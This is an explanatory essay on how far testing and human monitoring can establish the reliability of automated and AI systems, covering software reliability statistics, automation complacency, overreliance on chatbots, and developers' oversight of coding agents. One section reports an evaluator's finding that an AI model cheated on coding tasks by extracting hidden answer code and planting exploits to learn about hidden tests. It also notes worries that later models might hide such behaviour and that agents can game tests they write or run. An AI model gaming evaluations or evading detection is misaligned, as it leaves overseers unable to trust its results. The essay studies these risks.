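A failure rate of 0.3 per cent may be acceptable for delivery routes but disastrous for aircraft controls. Littlewood and Strigini's main example is a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

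They asked how long a program will keep working after it has run for t hours without a failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that it lasts another t hours is

t/(t + t) = 1/2.

An observer with no prior knowledge of a system would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to give even odds that it will run for another billion. Prior knowledge shortens the wait only if it is already very strong. For example, a thousand-hour test can justify expecting a million hours without failure only if the observer almost believed that before the test.

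In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

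Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and those that remain are harder to find and individually matter less. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

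Computers have since become much faster, so developers can run far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still consider it valid. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence. They say that once developers can easily run huge numbers of tests, the main doubts are whether the test environment is realistic and whether the failure detector works. For example, simulating a billion valve instructions is of little use if the simulator doesn't model cracked joints.

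Knowledge of how a program works can replace much of the testing. In Ray and Thakkar's example, a proof that the program always behaves correctly on inputs below 50 covers 99.4 per cent of ordinary use, so testers can concentrate on the rest. On programs with rare failures in particular regions of the input, their tool needed as little as a hundredth of the runs that plain sampling did. Such a proof requires a program whose logic an automated solver can analyse, and nothing comparable is available for a plan that no one can check.

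### Why did one AI model get scores of 11 and 270 hours?

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different scores depending on what counted as success. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work for two hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

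METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

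| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's capabilities, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

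Someone who checked only whether the final answers passed would have arrived at the 270-hour estimate. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR recognising cheating, and any cheating it missed still counts as success. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to evade detection. That concern is reasonable, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret unless testers can also examine how the developer trained and monitored the model. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle this without deep access to internal systems.

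### How do people misread success?

People also make mistakes when the warning signs are visible. In experiments published in 2008, management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of them from NASA, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but depending on the version they read, the mission succeeded, narrowly escaped disaster by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

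In a related experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who learned that earlier drives had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, although everyone was told the same probability of damage. Because that probability was fixed, the earlier successes made the drive feel safer even though the danger was the same. They would have been a good reason to lower the estimate of the danger if that estimate had been uncertain.

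Near misses had a similar effect at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged these seals on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk, and took the shuttle's safe return as support for that judgement. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the organisation's rules, so she did not blame the disaster on a few reckless managers.

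Shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. Even 24 flights without problems could not have ruled out a loss rate of about 12 per cent. Seals had been damaged on some of those flights, which made the record weaker evidence of safety, and Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. A seal failed and all seven crew members died. Similarly, if the city's operators often cancel a valve instruction at the last moment, they should count those near misses as evidence against the system.

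### Does trial and error work when the problem stays hidden?

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that this fails when a problem does not show up in testing, because people don't know there is anything to fix. His example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. Some developers fix bugs, but the easier way to earn the bonus is to remove the messages, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval has the same effect.

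In his second example, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works as promised, and the owner shares the plans online. But the design is easy to turn into a bomb, which nobody thought to ask about. More tests of whether the generator produces power would not have revealed this. Leaded petrol is a real example of a delayed problem. It made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory engine tests could not show what decades of lead exposure would do to people.

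Critics objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. They argued that training on human approval fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still turn failure into success in a moderately difficult case. Wentworth replied that such cases are rare, because companies already fix the faults that customers can see. Another critic argued that the number of attempts matters more, since repeated trials may eventually find a solution but one irreversible disaster can end the process. Wentworth also raises the objection that companies have always hidden problems without destroying humanity, and answers that it was hard to do that much damage with twentieth-century technology.

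The critics are right that detection is a matter of degree, and Wentworth gives little evidence that the middle cases are rare. But an average detection rate can hide the problem he describes. Suppose operators notice 90 per cent of burst mains and no slow leaks. If bursts and leaks are equally common, they notice 45 per cent of failures overall. It would be wrong to use that average to put a bound of 0.7 per cent on the failure rate after 1,000 clean instructions, because any failures could all have been slow leaks. The record limits the rate of bursts to about 0.33 per cent, but even a longer one would set no limit on the rate of leaks.

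### Is it reasonable to trust what works without knowing why?

Medicine offers the strongest case for relying on results. In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors rightly use many treatments whose mechanisms they do not know. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so an explanation can give doctors false confidence. London argued that verifying that a treatment works, or that an AI diagnosis is accurate, can matter more than explaining it. Demanding an explanation could also deprive patients of a more accurate system.

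A trial in heart medicine shows that checking outcomes can expose a mistake that checking the process missed. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and the mechanism seemed clear, so doctors gave survivors drugs that suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, however, patients who received either of two such drugs died more often than patients who received a placebo.

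In *Grounds for trust*, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply reliabilism to computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Reliabilism is the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't understand that process. People trust their eyesight in this way without understanding the retina. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, checks that its results hold under different assumptions, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. A run of good results contributes only to the third, and only if failures are recorded too. Their argument therefore doesn't justify trusting a system when its users know only that its results have looked good.

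London's argument also assumes that someone has verified the results, and medicine has advantages that many AI plans lack. A controlled trial compares similar patients with and without the drug, so a change that would have happened anyway appears in both groups. The city has no such comparison for its schedule. Trials can also use an outcome that the treatment cannot easily disguise, such as death, recorded by staff who do not know which patients received the drug. The city's schedule, however, affects which faults crews record. A drug also stays the same from one patient to the next, and researchers can define the kind of patient the results apply to. An AI system may change every month, and a business strategy that worked once may fail after competitors copy it.

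Some AI systems do have these advantages. A hospital can freeze one version of a model that reads X-rays, test it on new patients, and compare its answers with diagnoses that doctors later confirm by other means. London's argument applies well to that model, even if nobody understands its computation. The city could get some of these advantages by choosing half of its districts at random for the new schedule and paying a separate crew to look for leaks everywhere. Within a few years it would have good evidence about leaks and bursts, but the trial would still miss damage that takes decades to appear.

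## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

Most research suggests that the city's engineers will check new schedules less and less if the earlier ones worked well. That research began in aviation, after accidents in which crews relied on equipment that had stopped doing its job. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 left the plane on autopilot near Miami while they worked on a landing-gear light that would not come on. The autopilot stopped holding the altitude, probably because a pilot had bumped the controls, and nobody noticed the slow descent until the last few seconds. The crash killed 101 people. By 1976, researchers who studied incident reports for NASA were using the word "complacency" for crews who became less watchful because they wrongly assumed that all was well.

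### Why did Bainbridge call monitoring an impossible task?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws most of its examples from process control, the running of plants such as refineries and power stations. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators slow and unreliable. But they cannot automate everything, so the operators must do whatever remains, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators no longer practise, and Bainbridge argued that people cannot watch the system well either.

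In studies from the 1940s, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm must therefore monitor the display, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks, which is even rarer than an event on the display. Managers can make operators write down the readings every hour, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

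Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. If a water main starts to leak, a controller that keeps the pressure steady will run the pump harder, and the pressure gauge will look normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Her last point applies most directly to AI plans. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more precise criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a poor test of what is acceptable, which is why she wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

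Bainbridge's solution was to make the computer decide using methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. But she cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

Her paper is a short argument from examples and earlier studies, with no experiment of her own. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for places where her ironies persisted.

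### What did the first experiments find?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

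After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently, and equally well with either routine.

This result changes Bainbridge's explanation. People stopped watching when other work competed for their attention and the machine gave them no sign that it had changed. If boredom were the whole problem, they should have done worst when they had nothing to do but watch. But boredom may matter much more in a real plant, where an operator may wait months for a failure, than in a laboratory, where researchers have to produce failures often enough to count them.

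In another experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises the experiment, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

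There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six, and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. They also followed about 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

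Even so, the aid improved the total score by five events in a hundred. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct answers on ordinary events and lost about 6 on the other twelve. Relying on it was therefore a mistake only if an error on one of those twelve was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error. In aviation it could easily be far more harmful, because the events that automation gets wrong may include the emergencies.

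On average, the students believed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Even though they thought it missed almost one event in five, they failed to watch for the ones it missed.

Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. She also compared the aid to a team member, because people tend to make less effort when they share a job. Her data fit this explanation. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their errors rather than describing what caused them.

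### How does attention explain complacency?

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together two decades of such findings in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. People with several tasks must divide their attention, and they give less of it to a machine that seems to be working well. How much less depends on their attitude to technology, their workload, and how reliable and consistent the machine is.

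Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one becomes easier. Parasuraman and Manzey compared this to what psychologists call learned carelessness. A failure that the person notices makes skipping the next check harder.

This can explain both kinds of error. People who aren't watching the gauges will miss an event that the aid doesn't announce, and even those who look may not take in what the gauges show, as happened to some people in the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues. Eye-tracking also supports this account. In a 2005 study, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman found that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to flag had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. An AI aid can also omit important information. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) found that models asked to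 work up a lung nodule often left out life-threatening findings that they reported when asked for all findings.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Experts can also fail to check a machine, as pilots did in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alert system falsely reported one, nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, they wrote that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

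The claim about training is slightly too strong. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Working with a partner made no difference, and neither did the prompt. Students who were allowed to verify the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those who were required to verify them followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. This training helped, but they still followed over 40 per cent of the wrong instructions. It also did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. It may be easier to remember to question an instruction on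 the screen than to look for a problem nobody has mentioned.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action, or carry the action out. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects its users. More automation improved performance while the automation worked and, less clearly, reduced workload. But it also made people less aware of what was going on and worse at coping when the automation failed. This harm seemed most likely once automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

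Aviation Today describes an experiment that fits this pattern. Some crews used paper checklists, and others had equipment that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. Seventy-five per cent of the crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using paper checklists.

When a model only predicts which sewers will break, people still have to decide what to do about them. That means thinking about the network, so they may notice if a prediction makes no sense. The fictional city's AI also chooses the jobs, so the engineers can approve a month's work without thinking about any particular pipe.

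Some evidence suggests that this result does not extend to every workplace. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they did not find the predicted trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Trained operators who work as a crew with many sources of information may be able to recover in ways that a student at one screen cannot. The general pattern is plausible for AI plans, but the size of the effect probably varies between settings.

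### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking takes time that people could spend on something else, so nobody should check everything. Let p be the error rate that a person believes the machine has, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. On average a check prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays for itself when

p × d × L > c.

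Suppose a city engineer spends $20 of working time on each valve instruction she checks. She catches 80 per cent of harmful instructions, and a cracked joint costs $5,000. Checking pays as long as she believes that p is above

c / (d × L) = 20 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 0.005,

or 0.5 per cent. If she believes that 2 per cent of instructions are harmful, each check saves $80 on average. If she believes that only 0.3 per cent are, a check saves $12 and costs $20, so she stops.

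| Situation | c | d | L | Checking stops when p is believed to be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $20 | 0.8 | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| The loss is ten times larger | $20 | 0.8 | $50,000 | 0.05% |
| She can rarely spot the error | $20 | 0.05 | $5,000 | 8% |
| She can rarely spot it, and looking takes ten times as long | $200 | 0.05 | $5,000 | 80% |

As a plan gets harder to check, d falls and c usually rises. In the last row, checking would waste money even if the engineer thought that three in four instructions were harmful. She should probably refuse to use such a system, but if her only choice is whether to check, she is right to skip the check. An engineer who signs a plan she cannot assess may therefore be behaving sensibly, but her signature is not evidence that the plan is safe.

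The same reasoning can apply to a whole organisation, which is why Gan and Gan write that low reserves of human checking skill "need not reflect complacency".

The rule can fail because p is only the engineer's belief about the error rate. Suppose she starts with no idea of the rate, checks every instruction, and finds nothing wrong in about 250 checks. Because she catches only 80 per cent of errors, these count as about 200 perfect checks. Her best estimate of p is then about 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent, so she stops checking. But the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, each check would save an average of $60 at a cost of $20, so leaving the next 1,000 instructions unchecked will cost the city about $40,000.

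Once the engineer stops checking, she gets no further evidence about p unless a failure comes to light in some other way. Without such evidence, her belief would stay the same even if the vendor released a new version with a much higher error rate. Overestimates of the system's reliability are therefore more likely to last than underestimates, because an engineer who underestimates it will keep checking and discover her mistake.

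The formula includes only the errors that a check prevents immediately, and leaves out what she learns from it about later instructions. Someone who will use the system for years should therefore keep checking some instructions even when the error rate is below the 0.5 per cent threshold. Checking a random 50 of the year's 1,000 instructions would cost her $1,000. If an update had raised the error rate to 5 per cent, those checks would give her an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one harmful instruction.

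A mistake about L also puts the stopping point in the wrong place. Suppose the engineer counts the cost of repairing the joint but forgets that the main supplies a hospital, which raises the real loss to $50,000. She stops at 0.5 per cent when she should continue down to 0.05 per cent. Just below her stopping point, each check she skips to save $20 costs the city almost $200 on average.

Her interests may also differ from the city's. The city pays for the pipe, while she risks only embarrassment or a bad review. If a cracked joint is as bad for her as losing $500, her personal stopping point is 5 per cent. The city can therefore end up with too few checks even if nobody is lazy or mistaken.

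### Is complacency a real phenomenon?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used similar reasoning to criticise the research on complacency. They argued that missing a failure does not prove someone was careless, because even a person who checks at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere. An engineer who rightly checks one instruction in twenty will miss most of the harmful ones. To identify complacency, researchers must therefore compare how often a person checks with how often they should, but the early experiments mostly counted missed failures.

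Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different objection in 2004. They called complacency a folk model, a familiar word that sounds like an explanation but only renames the problem. If investigators say that a crew missed the descent because they were complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the descent, they have explained nothing. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) criticised the term "over-reliance" for similar reasons. People miss problems for many reasons, and a term that suggests a single cause leads managers towards training or new procedures, which address only some of those reasons.

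In 2008 Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied to such criticism by arguing that related ideas, such as trust in automation and situation awareness, were measurable and well supported. Parasuraman and Manzey then defended complacency itself. Researchers can measure where people look separately from whether they miss a failure. The attention account also predicts that monitoring gets worse when other tasks compete for attention and the machine behaves consistently, which experiments could have disproved.

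The eye-tracking evidence answers the charge that the concept of complacency is circular. It is a weaker answer to Moray and Inagaki, because it can show that people looked less, but not that they looked too little. Manzey and colleagues came closer to showing that in their life-support experiments, where they knew exactly which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. But under the cost model some checks are not worth making, so complete verification is not always the right standard.

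The experimental evidence is mixed. Reasonable sampling could explain why people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had no other task, since they gave up almost nothing by looking. It less easily explains the results for people whose automated routine was constantly poor. They had the most reason to watch it, yet the constant condition as a whole did worse than the variable one.

The students in the 1999 experiment believed that the aid was often wrong and could check it at a glance, so their failure to check it suggests neglect. But they were there for course credit and nothing bad happened if they made an error, so they may not have cared. It would help to know whether students who thought the aid less reliable checked it more. Skitka's table of correlations suggests that they did, because students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but she claims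 the opposite in her text.

The false engine fire is better evidence of neglect. The pilots were experts, the simulated stakes were high, and the pilots said that an alert alone was not enough. They failed by their own standard, so the researchers did not need to calculate one. People who look at the right reading without taking it in are also hard to describe as sampling reasonably, because they make the effort to check and learn nothing from it.

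A better experiment would tell people the true error rate, then vary the loss from an error, the time a check takes and the other work they have to do. It would plant known errors, record every check, and pay people according to the losses they prevent. People who sample sensibly would check more when the loss rises, less when checking takes longer, and at a steady rate when conditions stay the same. Checking less every hour under the same conditions, or ignoring a tenfold increase in the loss, would be neglect. Researchers would also have to hide the error rate from another group, to see whether people keep making a few random checks when they have no other source of information.

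The city could run a simple version of this test by asking the engineers, before the new schedule starts, how many jobs in a hundred they ought to examine, and why. If they say ten and the log shows a year later that they examine two, the city should ask what has changed. The engineers may have learned that the schedule is safer than they expected, or they may have more work and less time. If they can't give a reason like these, it is fair to call the change complacency.

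## How much do people overrely on current AI systems?

The aids in the older experiments could report only that a gauge had turned red or an engine had caught fire. A chatbot will answer almost any question and give reasons, and people often follow it when it is wrong. In one recent experiment, people who consulted a chatbot followed about 80 per cent of its wrong answers. Some of them would have given a wrong answer anyway, so this figure overstates how often they overrelied on it.

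### How do researchers measure overreliance?

Suppose an engineer at the water utility has to decide, for each of 100 valves, whether to open it now or wait. She writes down her own answer, looks at the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. The AI is right about 80 valves and wrong about 20.

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Her final decision | Valves | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
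| Right | Right | Keeps her answer | 56 | Nothing about reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | 18 | Justified reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | 6 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | 5 | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | 7 | Justified self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps her answer | 8 | Overreliance only if a check would have caught the error |

She ended up with the AI's wrong answer for 13 of the 20 valves it got wrong, so she accepted wrong advice 65 per cent of the time. But she had the right answer at first for only 12 of those 20 valves, and she gave it up for five of the 12, or 42 per cent. The second rate is lower because it leaves out the eight valves she would have got wrong without the AI. She also rejected 6 of the 24 corrections she should have accepted. The AI still helped her overall, because her correct answers rose from 68 to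 81.

Her final decisions match the AI's for 87 valves, but this figure alone doesn't show how good her judgement is. A colleague who accepted all 80 of the AI's right answers and seven of its wrong ones would also match it on 87 valves, and would get 93 right. Another who accepted all 20 wrong answers and 67 of the right ones would match it just as often but get only 67 right.

To measure overreliance, researchers must know the correct answers. They also need either the answers people give before seeing the AI's answer or a comparison group without AI. Asking people to answer first may change the result, because people who have committed to an answer may examine the AI's answer more carefully.

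### What happens when a chatbot gives wrong answers?

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports three experiments that used a comparison group. Participants answered seven questions from a test in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

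Participants could choose how much to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of them without AI. The third had 450, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

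| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. So they followed the chatbot on about 42 per cent of the questions it got wrong (0.528 × 0.798). But their accuracy on those questions was only 14.3 percentage points lower than that of people without AI. If the chatbot affected only those who followed it, about a third of the wrong answers they followed (14.3/42) replaced answers that would have been right.

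The others may still count as overreliance, because a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the error. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence rating to 77 per cent, against 65 per cent without AI, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

With the bonus and feedback, people followed 58 per cent of wrong answers, down from 80 per cent. Shaw and Nave conclude that this reduced cognitive surrender without eliminating it. But the bonus and feedback also made people much better at answering alone. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points with the bonus and feedback and by 11.7 points without. The difference between these losses is uncertain because the figures for working alone come from one question per person, but there is no sign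 that the loss shrank.

"Surrender" is also a stronger word than the data support. The experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so we can't tell who checked badly from who did not check. Participants also had good reason to expect a popular chatbot to solve a short puzzle, and nobody had told them that it would often be wrong. Those who received feedback after every question had less reason to trust it, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

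### Do trained doctors notice the errors?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

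Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If all six cases counted equally and the whole difference came from the three altered ones, the errors lowered scores on those three by an average of about 28 points.

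The trial measured how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than with good advice, which is a different quantity from the 14.3 points in the first Wharton experiment. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show that flawed advice made doctors worse than they would have been alone. Some of the difference may come from good advice helping the other group.

Experience seems to reduce overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced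 radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

People still make such mistakes when the consequences are real, though they may be more careful than these participants, who knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. Neither case involved a language model.

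### Do explanations help people notice errors?

An AI system's explanation can help people find its mistakes, but it can also make those mistakes more convincing. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

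Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether to use an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested exits from mazes. In hard mazes, an explanation that highlighted the route let people check the suggested exit without solving the maze, and they accepted fewer wrong exits. In easy mazes, where they could check the exit without help, the explanation made little difference. Explanations that took more effort to follow were less useful, and a larger reward for correct answers reduced overreliance.

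This fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because a useful explanation makes a check easier or more likely to catch an error. Suppose the AI tells the city to inspect a certain main first because its pressure fell twice in March. An engineer can look up the March readings in a minute. If the AI says only that the order of jobs improves the network's resilience, it gives her nothing she can check.

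People may treat the second kind of explanation as evidence anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, though a citation is useful only to someone who opens the source. The Wharton experiments cannot show how much the chatbot's rationales contributed to people's reliance on its answers, because it gave a rationale whether the answer was right or wrong.

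### How do developers oversee coding agents?

An agent may edit dozens of files and run hundreds of commands before it finishes a task, so a developer has to choose what to examine. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers often put considerable work into instructions and plans before the agent started, but they rarely watched it work.

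Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it then did, and reviewed the plan instead of the longer code. One read only the plan and the result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." But an agent can depart from its plan. Another developer who relied on plans had seen agents make an important technical decision and then forget it hours later.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would have to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product needed. Several recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests, and agents often write those too. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested how well four coding agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could write checks from written specifications. No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63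 per cent of the 291 tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others raised false alarms because they demanded more than the specification did.

Good tests can also stop being good evidence if an agent can run them while it works. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that a passing score then does not show that the agent built what the user wanted. This is Goodhart's law again, with the test as the proxy. A developer who keeps some tests hidden from the agent has better evidence than one who shares them all.

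When the task was unfamiliar, developers tended to trust the agent because they had no way to judge it. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." But someone new to Go may not recognise a mistake even after reading every line. Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence if both agents make the same mistakes, as it is with the separately written programs that Littlewood and Strigini discuss.

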